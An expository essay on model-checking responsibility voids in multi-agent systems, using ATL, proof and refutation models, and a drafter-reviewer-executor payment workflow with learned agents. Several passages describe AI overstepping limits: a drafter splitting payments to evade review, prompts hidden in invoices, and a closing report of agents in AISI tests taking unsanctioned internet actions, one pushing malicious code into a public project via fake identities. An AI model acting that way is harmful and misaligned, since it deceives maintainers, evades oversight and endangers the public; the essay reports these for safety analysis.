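# Building Sound Game Models of Learned AI Agents to Check Who Is Responsible for Harm

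## What a responsibility check assumes about the agents

A multi-agent system is a set of programs, robots or people that act in a shared environment, where the outcome depends on what all of them do. When such a system causes harm, people want to know who is responsible. Sometimes nobody is, because every agent did its part and none of them could have stopped the result alone. Researchers call this a responsibility gap or a responsibility void, and Duijf's book *The Logic of Responsibility Voids* (2022) is devoted to it. The terms also cover harm done by an agent that lacks the moral standing to take blame, such as a child or (perhaps) an AI system. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) separates this second kind of void from the first, structural kind. Structural voids depend only on who can do what, so a designer can look for them before the system runs.

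A responsibility check can be done by model checking. An engineer writes a finite model of the system and states a property in a formal logic, and a program exhaustively checks whether the property holds in the model. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman published in 2002, is the usual logic for questions about what groups of agents can bring about. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes this kind of verification as well established for classical multi-agent systems, but reports no known work connecting it to language-model agents in the paper's own area, conformance to negotiation protocols.

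The verdict of a responsibility check applies to the model of the agents. If the model gives a car brakes that the real car lacks, the check will wrongly identify that car as able to prevent a crash, however carefully the program searched.

### The game model, piece by piece

A small office workflow with three agents serves as an example. A drafter D has a payment request and can submit it or hold it. If D submits, a reviewer R can approve or reject it. If R approves, an executor E can pay or stop. Suppose the request is wrong, such as a fake invoice. The money leaves only if D submits, R approves and E pays, in that order.

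*Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) uses a model called a concurrent epistemic game structure. It includes a finite set of agents, here D, R and E, and a finite set of states. Five states are enough for the workflow: q0 (request drafted), q1 (submitted), q2 (approved), q3 (wrong payment sent) and q4 (closed without payment). The model also has a finite set of actions, here the six named above plus "wait" for any agent whose turn it isn't. A function d lists the actions available to each agent in each state. For example, d(R, q1) contains approve and reject, while d(R, q0) contains only wait.

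A transition function o takes a state and one action from every agent, and returns the next state. The function is deterministic, so the same joint action in the same state always leads to the same next state. From q1, approve leads to q2 and reject leads to q4. States q3 and q4 each lead only to themselves.

The last part of the model is epistemic. Each agent a has an indistinguishability relation, written ∼a, which links the states that look the same to a. An agent must have the same available actions in any two states it cannot tell apart, because otherwise it could tell them apart by looking at its options. Without these relations, the model is an ordinary concurrent game structure, which *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) describes as a graph whose nodes are states of the world and whose edges are labelled with the agents' actions.

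### What counts as being able to prevent something

Yazdanpanah and colleagues use memoryless strategies, which assign an action to every state without regard to earlier states. With perfect recall of the past, the general problem is undecidable, according to a proof that *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) cites. A strategy is *uniform* if it prescribes the same action in all states that the agent cannot tell apart. This restriction excludes plans that the agent could not carry out, such as a reviewer rejecting fake invoices and approving real ones when the two look identical.

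A coalition is any set of agents, including a single agent. It *precludes* a harm from state q if its members have uniform strategies that, when followed together from q, keep the system out of every harmful state no matter what the other agents do. The ATL formula for this is ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩□¬harm, which means that coalition Γ can ensure that harm never occurs.

This definition involves an important choice about which states a strategy must succeed from. Naumov and Tao use the example of drawing straws. Alice holds a short and a long straw, and Bob picks left or right without knowing which is which. "Always pick right" is a uniform strategy because it treats the two situations alike. Suppose the long straw is on the right. On the *objective* reading, a strategy only has to succeed from the actual state, so Bob could have avoided the short straw. On the *subjective* reading, the same strategy must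 succeed from every state Bob considers possible, so he could not have. Naumov and Tao reasonably find it unacceptable to blame Bob for bad luck. Yet Yazdanpanah and colleagues define ability in the objective sense.

*Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) treats the subjective reading as the more standard one in ATL, and notes that for simple formulas the subjective and objective readings agree wherever the coalition is certain of the current state. An agent that has an ability under the subjective reading also has it under the objective one, but not the reverse. The subjective reading is therefore the more cautious choice for a safety check, because under it agents are credited with less ability to prevent harm.

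Uniformity also makes the check harder to compute. For agents with perfect information, *Fixpoint Approximation* gives a running time proportional to the number of transitions multiplied by the length of the formula. With uniform strategies, the problem becomes Δ₂ᴾ-complete, so it can be solved in polynomial time with calls to a solver for NP-hard problems. The checker can no longer evaluate each state separately, because an agent must make the same choice in every state that looks the same to it.

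### Forward and backward responsibility

Yazdanpanah and colleagues define two kinds of group responsibility on this basis. A coalition is *forward responsible* for a set of bad states in state q if it can preclude them from q and no smaller coalition inside it can. Given a history that ended in a bad state, a coalition is *backward responsible* if it could have precluded the bad states from some state on that history and no smaller coalition inside it could have. Forward responsibility helps with planning, while backward responsibility is used to investigate harm that has already happened.

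Their running example is a poisoning. Four community leaders, North, East, West and South, visit a king. North and East carry pills with 1 and 3 grams of poison, while West and South carry pills with 3 and 5 grams of an antidote. A gram of one cancels a gram of the other, and 4 leftover grams of either are lethal. North and East get access to the king's cup first, then West and South, and nobody sees what the others did. All four drop their pills in, so the cup holds 4 grams of poison and 8 of antidote, and the 4 leftover grams of antidote kill the king.

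No single leader could have saved the king. South might have kept the 5-gram pill back, for example, but if West had done the same, the poison would have been fatal. Some pairs could have saved him. If West had dropped 3 grams and South nothing, the king would have survived whatever North and East chose. The responsible groups are North–South, East–South, West–South and North–East–West. North–West–South could also have saved him, but the minimality clause excludes it because West and South could have done so without North. Without this clause, any bystander added to a capable pair would share the blame.

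A theorem links the two notions. A coalition is backward responsible for a harm on a given history if and only if it was forward responsible in one of the states on that history. An investigator can therefore test for backward responsibility by checking forward responsibility in each state along it.

However, the theorem needs a small repair. The paper's formal definition of backward responsibility appears to require minimality over the whole history, meaning that no smaller group could have prevented the harm at *any* point. Its later translation into ATL requires minimality only at the state in question. Suppose two agents could stop a harm on Monday only by acting together, but by Tuesday one of them could stop it alone. The pair was forward responsible on Monday, but it is not minimal over the whole history because one member would have sufficed on Tuesday. The step from forward to backward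 responsibility therefore fails on the whole-history reading but holds on the state-by-state one. The reverse step holds on both.

### When nobody could have stopped it

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) finds that "gap" and "void" are used for many different ways of lacking a responsible agent, including cases where a group is responsible but none of its members is. The poisoned king is one such case. Any definition therefore has to state which coalitions count. A workable definition of a responsibility void is a reachable harm that no coalition of the kind that counts was able to preclude at any point on the way to it. The king's death is a void if only single agents count, but not if pairs count too.

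Yazdanpanah and colleagues check one history at a time, after the fact. A designer needs to cover every history that could lead to harm, and their definitions yield a method for doing so. The designer marks every state from which at least one admitted coalition can preclude the harm, then deletes the marked states. Any remaining path from the starting state to a harmful state is a void, and if no such path remains, there are no voids.

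This procedure does not check minimality, and usually it doesn't have to. Suppose the admitted coalitions are closed under taking subsets, meaning that any non-empty part of an admitted coalition is also admitted. "All single agents" and "all groups of at most three" both qualify. If an admitted coalition could have precluded the harm somewhere on a history, we can remove members one at a time for as long as the rest could still have precluded it. This leaves a minimal coalition. It is not empty, because the harm happened and so the empty coalition could not have precluded it, and it is therefore admitted by closure. So an admitted coalition with the power to prevent exists exactly when an admitted *responsible* coalition exists, and the no-void check can ignore the minimality clause. The argument holds on both readings of minimality, so the problem with the theorem does not affect it.

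The minimality clause can give the wrong result when the admissible teams are not closed under taking subsets. Suppose a firm holds only whole teams to account, and its one admissible team is D and R together. The team can stop a bad payment, but it is not minimal, because D could have done so alone. D alone is not an admissible team, so a check with the minimality clause would report a responsibility void even though the harm was easy to prevent. Minimality belongs in the later step, when someone has to name the responsible agents in the report.

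### The payment workflow under the check

In the workflow, only the history q0, q1, q2, q3 leads to the wrong payment. At q0 each of the three agents can preclude it, since D can hold, R can plan to reject, and E can plan to stop. At q1 only R and E still can, and at q2 only E can. Each agent is therefore a responsible coalition by itself, and there is no void among single agents. This does not depend on what the agents can see, since "always reject" is uniform even for a reviewer that cannot read.

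This verdict is very reassuring, but it comes with two qualifications. The first is that although the payment workflow has no void, it has a lot of the opposite problem, which Jiang and Naumov (2025) call diffusion: several agents are responsible at once, and each can blame the others. Their paper, *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, studies systems like this one, in which every agent acts once in a fixed order. In their example, two factories pollute a river, and the fish die only if both pollute it. Either factory could have saved the fish, so both are responsible.

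The other qualification is that only one outcome counts as a harm. Naumov and Tao require more, since their "gap-free" mechanisms must have a responsible agent for *every* outcome. They analyse the rule for launching American nuclear missiles, where the President must give the order and two officers must turn their keys together. Any of the three can prevent a launch, but if a launch was needed and didn't happen, there may be nobody who could have guaranteed it. The workflow has the same flaw when a payment was due. If D holds the payment, D couldn't have forced it through, because R might have rejected it. Naumov and Tao prove that with perfect information and a yes/no outcome, a mechanism is gap-free only if every path passes through a point where a single agent could force either result. Most designers would rather not build such a mechanism, so it makes sense to run the check on a list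 of specified harms.

The test is also strict, because an agent must be able to guarantee that the harm is avoided. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) describes two cars approaching a snowy junction. Even if its driver brakes, the first car fails to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. If both drivers brake, there is still a 0.12 chance of a crash, so they cannot rule one out even together. The strict test therefore treats a crash as a responsibility void even when neither driver brakes. Mu and Najib instead assign degrees of responsibility, which are 0.64 for the first car and 0.24 for the second when both drivers refuse to brake. *Voids or Fragmentation* (Braham and van Hees) also requires less than a guarantee. It holds a person who contributed to an outcome responsible if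 another choice would have made that contribution less likely.

A rival approach identifies who *caused* the harm. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first, a causal analysis picks out Suzy. Yazdanpanah and colleagues pick out the pair, because the bottle would have shattered even without her throw. Kerkhove and colleagues show that a group's choice is an actual cause of an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy that would avoid it *if the other agents behaved as the causal model prescribes*. Preclusion drops that condition and lets the others do anything they can. This suits a check made before deployment, when nobody knows what the others will do, but it makes the result depend heavily on the list of actions available to them.

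### What is actually known about each piece

For hand-coded agents, the list is part of the program. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the input format of model checkers such as MCMAS. The designer declares variables for the environment and for each agent, says which environment variables each agent can observe, and writes a protocol that gives the legal actions. These declarations determine the indistinguishability relation, since two states look the same to an agent if they agree on everything it can read. Because n yes/no variables can describe 2ⁿ states, checking a compact description can be much harder, though this is not a problem for three office workers and five states. He and colleagues prove that the ATL check on such descriptions is complete for the class Pᴺᴱˣᴾ, far beyond the Δ₂ᴾ of the written-out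 version. Jiang and Naumov find that even for agents who act once in a fixed order, the no-void check on a compact description is Π₃-complete. The "for all, exists, for all" pattern of that class matches the question being checked, which is whether for every harmful run there is an agent with an action that avoids the harm for all later moves of the others.

Neural policies are networks trained to map observations to actions. Researchers have studied how to verify them, and *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) cites work on their strategic abilities in particular. They are harder to fit into a responsibility check because a trained policy is already a strategy. Mu and Najib note that once every agent follows a given strategy, the game becomes essentially a Markov chain, a model that gives the probability of each next state and leaves no choices open, so no agent could have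 done otherwise. To ask about responsibility, the modeller has to put back options that the policy does not take, and which options they put back can determine the verdict.

With language-model agents, almost every component of the game model is in doubt. *Strat-Reasoner* (2026) models a two-player game between such agents with the dialogue history as the state, and calls the space of possible outputs "effectively infinite". *MINDGAMES* (2026), an arena for testing such agents, defines the action space as every token sequence a model can generate, and separates out the admissible sequences, which are those the game engine accepts in a given state. The scaffolding around the model is less in doubt. *Lean4Agent* (2026) verifies properties of the workflow graph, such as which steps can be reached, without reference to the language model inside the steps. For the model itself, *A Vocabulary for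 Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) takes the view that run-time behaviour is what one can measure.

It is tempting to let a language model write the game model from a plain description. The evidence so far is not encouraging. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, report that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of such translations into a standard planning language had the right meaning, and they warn that verification may run on an inaccurate formal model. One benchmark is thin evidence, but a model with wrong actions in it is exactly the failure that a responsibility check cannot detect from the inside. (A checker can return "unknown" if the model is too coarse, but not if the model is simply wrong.)

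The table covers each component in turn. Entries without a cited source are a plain reading of how such systems work.

| Component | Hand-coded agent | Neural policy | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | The designer lists them | The designer lists them, though several may share one network | The workflow lists the roles, though several may share one model |
| States | Values of declared variables (He and colleagues) | Often continuous sensor readings, which someone must divide into finitely many states | The dialogue so far (*Strat-Reasoner*), plus whatever the tools can change |
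| Actions | A declared list | The output layer gives a list or a continuous range | Any token sequence (*MINDGAMES*), or a tool list if text has no other route to an effect |
| Available actions in a state | The protocol, which the program enforces | The environment's rules give the legal moves, but the trained policy may never take most of them | The interface gives the admissible calls, but not which of them the model would ever produce |
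| Indistinguishability | Follows from the variables that the agent can read | Identical inputs look the same, and which different inputs the network treats alike is hidden in the weights | The prompt is on record, but there is no list of the differences in wording that the model will pick up |
| Transitions | Written out in code | The network's part is computable, and the environment needs a model of its own | The dialogue grows by one message, and the effects of tools must come from their code or from recorded runs |

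## Bounding what each agent can do from below and above

A designer who cannot list everything a learned agent can do may still know some actions it has and some it lacks. The executor E in the payment workflow has paid invoices in every test, so it can certainly pay. If its only route to the bank is a tool with two commands, pay and stop, it can do at most those two things. For each state, the *lower bound* is the set of actions the agent certainly has, and the *upper bound* is the set of actions it might have. The agent's true set of actions includes everything in the lower bound and nothing outside the upper bound. Finding these bounds for a learned agent is a separate problem, so we assume for now that both are correct.

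An ordinary model checker needs a single list for each agent, though, so the designer has to choose which kind to use. Using either kind for every agent can give a false verdict.

### Why ordinary over-approximation is unsafe here

Engineers often check a simplified model in place of the real system. An *over-approximation* contains every run of the real system, and perhaps others. Jamroga and Kim (2022), in *Practical Abstraction for Model Checking of Multi-Agent Systems*, build such models by removing variables from the description of the agents, and they try the method on a postal voting procedure. They prove that any property of the form "on every path, ..." that holds in the over-approximation also holds in the original system. For example, if no run of the model reaches a harmful state, then no real run does, because every real run is also a run of the model. An *under-approximation*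 contains only real runs, so it is useful for refuting such properties, since any harmful run in it is also a run of the real system.

The claim "this coalition can prevent the harm" holds if the coalition has some strategy such that every run consistent with it avoids the harm. The claim is harder to satisfy when agents outside the coalition have extra actions, because these add runs, and easier when the coalition has extra actions, because these add strategies. An over-approximation adds both kinds of action, so the coalition may succeed in the model only by using an action it doesn't have in reality.

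This can happen even when the designer knows every detail of the system. Suppose E can stop a payment before the bank's daily cut-off but not after it. To keep the model small, the designer leaves out the clock, which merges the early and late versions of q2 into one state. An ordinary over-approximation gives the merged state every transition of either version, including stop. The check then finds that E can always prevent the wrong payment, which is false after the cut-off.

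Comparing the runs of two systems doesn't reveal this kind of problem either. *Alternating Refinement Relations* (Alur, Henzinger and colleagues, 1998) describes two processes that each control one yes/no variable. In a variant of the system, one process sets both variables whenever both are false. The joint behaviour stays the same, but that process has gained power at the other's expense.

### Which bound goes where

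To prove that a coalition *can* preclude a harm, we use its *proof model*, in which its members have their lower bounds and everyone else has their upper bounds. To prove that it *cannot*, we use its *refutation model*, which swaps these bounds.

Suppose the coalition has a uniform strategy in the proof model that keeps the system out of harmful states. The strategy uses only actions that the members really have, so they can follow it. The model also includes every action that the other agents really have. Every real run that follows the strategy is therefore also a run of the model, so it never reaches a harmful state.

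The argument for the refutation model is by contradiction. Suppose the coalition has no successful strategy in that model but has one in reality. The members' upper bounds include every action in that strategy, so it also exists in the refutation model. Since the coalition fails in that model, some run that follows the strategy reaches the harm while the other agents use only lower-bound actions. Those agents have the same actions in reality, so the strategy fails there too.

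Both arguments assume that the model has the right states, transitions and indistinguishability relations, and that every agent has at least one certain action in every state. Failure in the proof model proves nothing by itself, and neither does success in the refutation model, so if a coalition fails in the first and succeeds in the second, the verdict is *unknown*.

### Alternating simulation

So far the model and the real system have had the same states. A useful model usually has far fewer, so we need a way to compare games played on different sets of states. Alur and colleagues introduced one called alternating simulation. In their models, each agent moves by choosing a set of possible next states. The chosen sets have exactly one state in common, which becomes the next state. The definition of alternating simulation is easier to read if agents choose actions instead of sets.

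Let M be a model, S the real system and Γ a coalition. A relation H between states of M and states of S is an alternating Γ-simulation from M to S if any two related states s and t meet two conditions:

- s and t have the same labels, such as "harm".
- For every joint action of Γ at s, there is a joint action of Γ at t such that, for every joint action of the other agents at t, there is a joint action of the others at s for which the two resulting states are again related by H.

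Alur and colleagues also describe this as a game between an antagonist, who tries to break the match, and a protagonist, who tries to keep it. Each round has four steps:

1. The antagonist picks the coalition's actions in M.
2. The protagonist picks the coalition's actions in S.
3. The antagonist picks a next state in S that is consistent with step 2.
4. The protagonist picks a next state in M that is consistent with step 1 and matches the new state in S.

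The protagonist wins by keeping the match going forever. The payment workflow shows how the game catches errors. We give every state its own label, so only identical states match. If the coalition is D alone and the model wrongly lists hold among D's actions, the antagonist plays hold in the model, which leads to q4. The real D can only submit, so the real system goes to q1 and the match fails. If the coalition is R alone and the model omits a way for D to bypass review, the antagonist uses the bypass in step 3, and the protagonist has no matching move in step 4.

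If the protagonist can always win, then for every strategy of Γ in the model M there is a strategy of Γ in the real system S such that every run the S strategy allows matches a run the M strategy allows. So if Γ can avoid the harm in M, it can also avoid it in S. A Γ-simulation from M to S exists exactly when every ATL formula whose strategic quantifiers all refer to Γ holds in S if it holds in M. This result covers statements that Γ can do something, but not their negations. It also assumes perfect information, since strategies in this framework may depend on the whole history of states.

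For finite systems, a program can decide in polynomial time whether an alternating simulation exists, but it needs a full description of S, which nobody has for a learned agent. Building a proof model from correct bounds does not need that description, because such a model has a Γ-simulation to every system that fits the bounds, including the real one.

Each coalition needs its own model. Alur and colleagues show that a simulation for a group does not always work for its subgroups, and the payment workflow shows why. The model for the coalition of D and R uses D's lower bound because D is an insider, but the model for R alone must use D's upper bound because D is then an outsider.

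### Putting both bounds in one model

Alternating simulation can prove that a coalition has an ability, but showing a responsibility void requires proving an inability. In *Three-Valued Abstractions of Games* (2004), de Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan bound players' abilities from below and above in a single model. Each player has *must* moves, which exist in every more detailed version of the game, and *may* moves, which exist in some. The claim that a player can achieve a goal is true if the player's must moves are enough against all the opponent's may moves, false if even the player's may moves are not enough against the opponent's must moves, and unknown otherwise. The paper proves that adding detail can turn an unknown verdict into true or false but can never reverse a definite one.

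Their must moves can lead to a set of states instead of a single state. Suppose E's stop command cancels the payment in some situations and reverses it in others, and the model merges those situations. Neither result is certain, so the model has no must move to "cancelled" or to "reversed". But the payment certainly ends up as one or the other. A must move to the pair of states keeps this information, so the check can still show that E can prevent the harm.

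This framework covers games in which players take turns, and de Alfaro and colleagues warn that it does not apply directly to simultaneous moves. Ball and Kupferman (2006), in *An abstraction-refinement framework for multi-agent systems*, handle simultaneous moves with abstract alternating transition systems. Each agent has one set of transitions that over-approximates its power and another that under-approximates it. They write properties in the alternating μ-calculus, which can express everything that ATL can if agents have perfect information. Each formula is true, false or unknown in the abstract system, and a true or false result also holds in the real system.

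The assumption of perfect information lets a checker work one step at a time, since a coalition can avoid harm forever if it is safe now and can force the next state to be one from which it can avoid harm forever. *Agent-based Abstractions for Verifying Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Imperfect Information* (Belardinelli and Lomuscio, 2017) points out that this method breaks down under imperfect information, because agents' strategies must then be uniform.

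They therefore put the bounds on the agents themselves. Each agent has a local state, which represents everything it can observe, and two protocols, which list its must actions and may actions in that state. A strategy assigns an action to each local state, so it is automatically uniform. The statement "Γ can keep harm from ever occurring" is true if Γ has a strategy of must actions that avoids the harm against all may behaviour of the others. It is false if, for every strategy of may actions for Γ, the others have must behaviour that leads to the harm.

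Belardinelli and Lomuscio prove that definite verdicts carry over between any two systems related by a suitable simulation, and that merging each agent's local states produces a model related to the original in this way. Both theorems are for memoryless strategies and formulas that mention only one coalition. The proofs use the objective reading of ability. For the more cautious subjective reading, they give an extra condition and state without proof that it is sufficient.

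The paper's example is a tunnel controller that counts how often each of two trains has passed. The counters can grow without limit, so the system has infinitely many states. Recording only which counter is larger reduces the number of states to 162.

For members of the coalition, the definition of the merged model appears to count an action as a must action if it is available in *some* of the merged states. This needs correcting because it would repeat the cut-off mistake, making stop a must action for an executor that is sometimes too late to use it. A must action has to be available in *every* merged state, as the definition requires for agents outside the coalition. The tunnel example avoids the problem because its coalition is a single train, whose states the merging doesn't change.

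Imperfect information also complicates the four-step game, because the protagonist might give different answers in two situations that a coalition member cannot tell apart. The copied strategy would then no longer be uniform. *A Hennessy-Milner Theorem for ATL with Imperfect Information* (Belardinelli, Dima and colleagues, 2020) requires the protagonist to match whole uniform strategies across all the histories the coalition might confuse. If agents remember the past perfectly, no algorithm can decide in general whether two finite games match in both directions in this way.

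A checker can handle three values by running two ordinary checks. Belardinelli, Ferrando and colleagues (2023) do this in *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* for strategy logic, which is related to ATL but more expressive. Their tool splits the three-valued model into one ordinary model for proving a formula and another for refuting it, then passes both to the model checker MCMAS. They tested it on a scheduler that shares a resource among several processes. Without abstraction, a check with three processes took up to an hour, and checks with four or more exceeded the three-hour limit. With abstraction, the check for nine processes took under 30 seconds, although building the abstraction took another 18 minutes.

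These timings have limited relevance to responsibility because they are for checking a "nothing bad happens" property, namely that no two processes ever hold the resource at once, whatever strategies the agents use. The tool also gave a definite answer for 83% of 10,000 randomly generated formulas, but all the formulas were about the same scheduler, and an expert had chosen which states to merge.

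### The payment workflow with bounds

In the payment workflow, R is a simple program that can approve or reject, so its lower and upper bounds are the same. D has submitted requests in testing, so its lower bound at q0 is submit. It might also be able to hold a request or *split* one, which means sending the payment to E in parts too small to need review. D's upper bound is therefore submit, hold and split. Splitting leads from q0 straight to q2, where E's lower bound is pay and its upper bound is pay and stop.

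With the exact action lists, each of the three agents could alone preclude the wrong payment from q0. With these bounds, all three verdicts at q0 are unknown, because each agent fails in its proof model and succeeds in its refutation model. D can only submit in its proof model, after which R may approve and E may pay, but it can hold the request in its refutation model. R fails in its proof model because D might split the payment and avoid review, and succeeds in its refutation model because D can only submit and R can reject. E can only pay in its proof model but can stop in its refutation model.

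Some of the verdicts at later states are still definite, as the table shows.

| Can this agent alone preclude the wrong payment? | D | R | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| From q0 (request drafted) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| From q1 (submitted) | No | Yes | Unknown |
| From q2 (approved, or split to avoid review) | No | No | Unknown |

Hold, split and stop may each be real or not, so eight systems fit the bounds. The only one with a void among single agents is the system in which D can submit and split but not hold, and E can only pay.

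Suppose this is the true system. D splits the payment and E pays it, so the history is q0, q2, q3. At q0, D could not have prevented the payment, because if it had submitted the request instead, R might have approved it and E would have paid. R could not have prevented it either, because D could bypass review. E has no action at q2 except to pay. No single agent could have prevented the payment at any point, so the void is real.

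Here is what a designer would find by using the same kind of bound for every agent:

| Model | D's actions at q0 | E's actions at q2 | Result for single agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| True system | Submit, split | Pay | A void on q0, q2, q3 |
| Lower bounds for everyone | Submit | Pay | No void, because every harmful run passes through q1, where R can reject |
| Upper bounds for everyone | Submit, hold, split | Pay, stop | No void, because D can hold and E can stop |

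Both models wrongly show that there is no void. With lower bounds for everyone, the model leaves out the harmful route. With upper bounds for everyone, the model includes the route but also gives D and E each an action to block it, which neither has in reality. A designer who ran both checks as a precaution would probably trust the result more because they agree.

### What to do with an unknown verdict

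If the verdict is unknown because the model merges too many states, the usual remedy is *refinement*. The checker finds a state that causes the uncertainty, splits it and checks again. In the cut-off example, it splits the merged state q2 into an early and a late state, and finds that E can prevent the payment in the early state but not in the late one.

Ball and Kupferman give a refinement procedure for perfect information. In *Agent-based Refinement for Predicate Abstraction of Multi-Agent Systems*, Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Michaliszyn automatically identify candidates for splitting, which they call failure states. They use Craig interpolation, a technique from logic, to find new predicates that distinguish the merged cases. They demonstrate the method on an auction with infinitely many states.

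*An Abstraction-refinement Framework for Verifying Strategic Properties in Multi-agent Systems* (Belardinelli, Ferrando and Malvone, 2022) studies agents with imperfect information and perfect recall, for which the checking problem is undecidable. Its method approximates such a system with one that has perfect information, and refines the approximation when the verdict is unknown. Any definite verdict is correct, but repeated refinement is not guaranteed to produce one.

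The definition of "can" also matters. Lomuscio and Michaliszyn (2015), in *Verifying Multi-Agent Systems by Model Checking Three-valued Abstractions*, get a polynomial-time check by allowing non-uniform strategies, and they read their ability formulas as "*may* be able to ensure". In one of their examples, two agents each pick one of two actions, and the goal is for the picks to match. The first agent cannot ensure a match, but the verdict is "unknown" even though the model is complete, because "false" would require the second agent to be able to ensure a mismatch. This makes the method a poor fit for responsibility voids, since proving a void requires many definite verdicts of "cannot".

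These refinement procedures recover information that the abstraction left out of a more detailed description of the system. With learned agents, the designer may not know whether D can hold a request, and then there is no more detailed description to consult. Only new evidence or a change to the system can tighten the bounds.

Fortunately, one new fact can be enough. In the payment workflow, any of these three would prove that there is no void among single agents:

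- D can certainly hold a request, so D can preclude the wrong payment from q0.
- D certainly cannot split a payment, perhaps because the designer has blocked small transfers, so R can preclude it.
- E can certainly stop a payment, so E can preclude it.

Blocking the split is attractive because the verdict then depends on R, the one agent whose actions are fully known. Proving that there *is* a void requires showing the opposite of each of the three facts.

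### Three tasks that need different bounds

To prove that there is *no void*, the designer can mark and delete states as before, but marks a state only if an admitted coalition succeeds from it in that coalition's own proof model. The search for a remaining path to harm uses everyone's upper bounds, so it includes every real path. If only single agents count in the bounded workflow, only q1 is marked, so the path through split remains and the proof fails. If pairs also count, D can submit and R can reject, which keeps the money in the account whatever E does. This marks q0, where every run begins, so no path to harm remains and the proof succeeds.

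Proving that there *is* a void requires a path to harm that certainly exists, so every agent on the path must use lower-bound actions. At each state on the path, every admitted coalition must fail to prevent the harm in its refutation model. Adding members never removes a coalition's ability to prevent something, so testing the largest admitted coalitions is enough. In the workflow, the only path that certainly exists goes through q1, where R can reject, so the bounds cannot prove the void even when it is real.

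Identifying the *minimal responsible group* requires both kinds of model. The group must succeed in its proof model, and every smaller group inside it must fail in its refutation model. D and R together can certainly preclude the wrong payment from q0, but the verdicts on D alone and on R alone are unknown. The designer can therefore guarantee that there is a minimal responsible group of at most two agents, but can't yet say which group it is. If D can in fact hold requests, D is responsible by itself and the pair is not minimal. A single list of D's actions is not enough, because testing the pair uses the lower bound on D's actions and testing D alone uses the upper bound.

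The no-void proof also depends on the model containing every reachable harm, so the upper bounds must include every real route to harm and the labels must cover every kind of harm. A merged state that contains both harmful and harmless cases must count as harmful. If E can also email a client's bank details to a stranger, but no state in the model represents that leak, the check can correctly prove that there is no void for wrong payments even if nobody can prevent the leak.

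## Which actions a learned agent can be credited with

In the bounded payment workflow, the reviewer R was a simple program, and the designer could determine its actions from the code. Suppose the firm replaces R with a language model that still answers each request with one of two commands, approve or reject. The designer gives R 20 fake invoices, and R approves all of them. The designer has blocked split payments, so D can no longer bypass review. But the designer still doesn't know whether D can hold a request or E can stop a payment. If neither is possible, the verdict depends on whether R could have rejected the invoice.

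### Three meanings of "R could have rejected it"

On the *interface reading*, an agent can do whatever its interface permits. R has a reject command, so "always reject" is one of its strategies, and R can therefore preclude the wrong payment. This reading is easy to apply, but it credits R with a safeguard that nobody has seen it use.

On the *policy reading*, an agent can do whatever its deployed policy does with non-zero probability. After 20 approvals, the designer still doesn't know whether R can reject in this sense. The answer also depends on how the software is set to choose tokens (words or parts of words). A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software then usually draws one at random. The usual formula gives every token a probability above zero, so R would be able to reject, but also to give an irrelevant answer such as a poem. If the operator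 sets the software to always take the most likely token, R has only one possible answer to each prompt and could never have done otherwise. Changing this setting can change the verdict even if R approves practically every fake invoice either way.

A minimum probability would fix this, but the policy reading has a worse problem. The more consistently R approves fake invoices, the stronger the case that it couldn't have rejected them. R would therefore escape responsibility if it always approved them, but not if it sometimes rejected them.

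On the *elicitation reading*, an agent can do whatever some prompt or further training would bring out. Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to show what it can do. This reading is closer to how we judge people. We would say that a clerk who approves every invoice could have rejected one if a reminder from the manager would have led the clerk to do so.

However, someone has to write the reminder. Suppose the game model includes an administrator P, who chooses R's prompt, and R can reject only under a stricter prompt than the standard one. Neither can guarantee alone that the wrong payment is prevented, because P might keep the standard prompt and R might approve even under the stricter one. Together they can prevent it, so, as with the poisoned king, whether there is a responsibility void depends on whether a pair of agents can count as responsible. Further training is a weaker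 basis for crediting R with the action, because it replaces the deployed policy with a different one.

| Reading | Can R alone preclude the wrong payment from q1? | Is there a void among single agents if D can't hold and E can't stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Yes | No |
| Policy | Unknown after 20 approvals | Unknown |
| Elicitation, with the prompt treated as part of R | Yes, if a suitable prompt exists | No, if a suitable prompt exists |
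| Elicitation, with P choosing the prompt | Not under the standard prompt | Yes, if P keeps the standard prompt |

For a safety check, the designer can use these readings to set bounds on R's actions. The lower bound should contain only what R has done reliably with the prompt and settings it will have in deployment. The upper bound should contain everything the interface permits, including actions that only an unusual prompt would bring out, since an attacker could hide such a prompt in an invoice. At q1, R's lower bound contains only approve, and its upper bound contains approve and reject. The verdict on R was a definite yes when R was a program but is now unknown, so the proof that the workflow has no void no longer holds.

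The tests must also include invoices that R should reject. If all 20 invoices had been genuine, R would have been right to approve them all, and the designer would have learned nothing about how R treats fake ones.

### Getting an upper bound from what the agent can reach

To find an upper bound, the designer lists every channel through which the agent's output can have an effect, including tools, files, network connections and messages to people or other programs. The designer then works out what a very capable user could do with each channel, and with several in sequence.

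A designer who checks only single commands can easily miss a *composite action* such as D's split payment, which is made up of small requests that the rules permit one by one. The model must either include the states between the requests or list the whole series as one action.

Network access makes the list of possible actions very long, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks and ran it 122 times with seven models. They allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and turned off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full capability.

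AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet, spread across 10 of the 122 runs. Some were directed at real people. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to push for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

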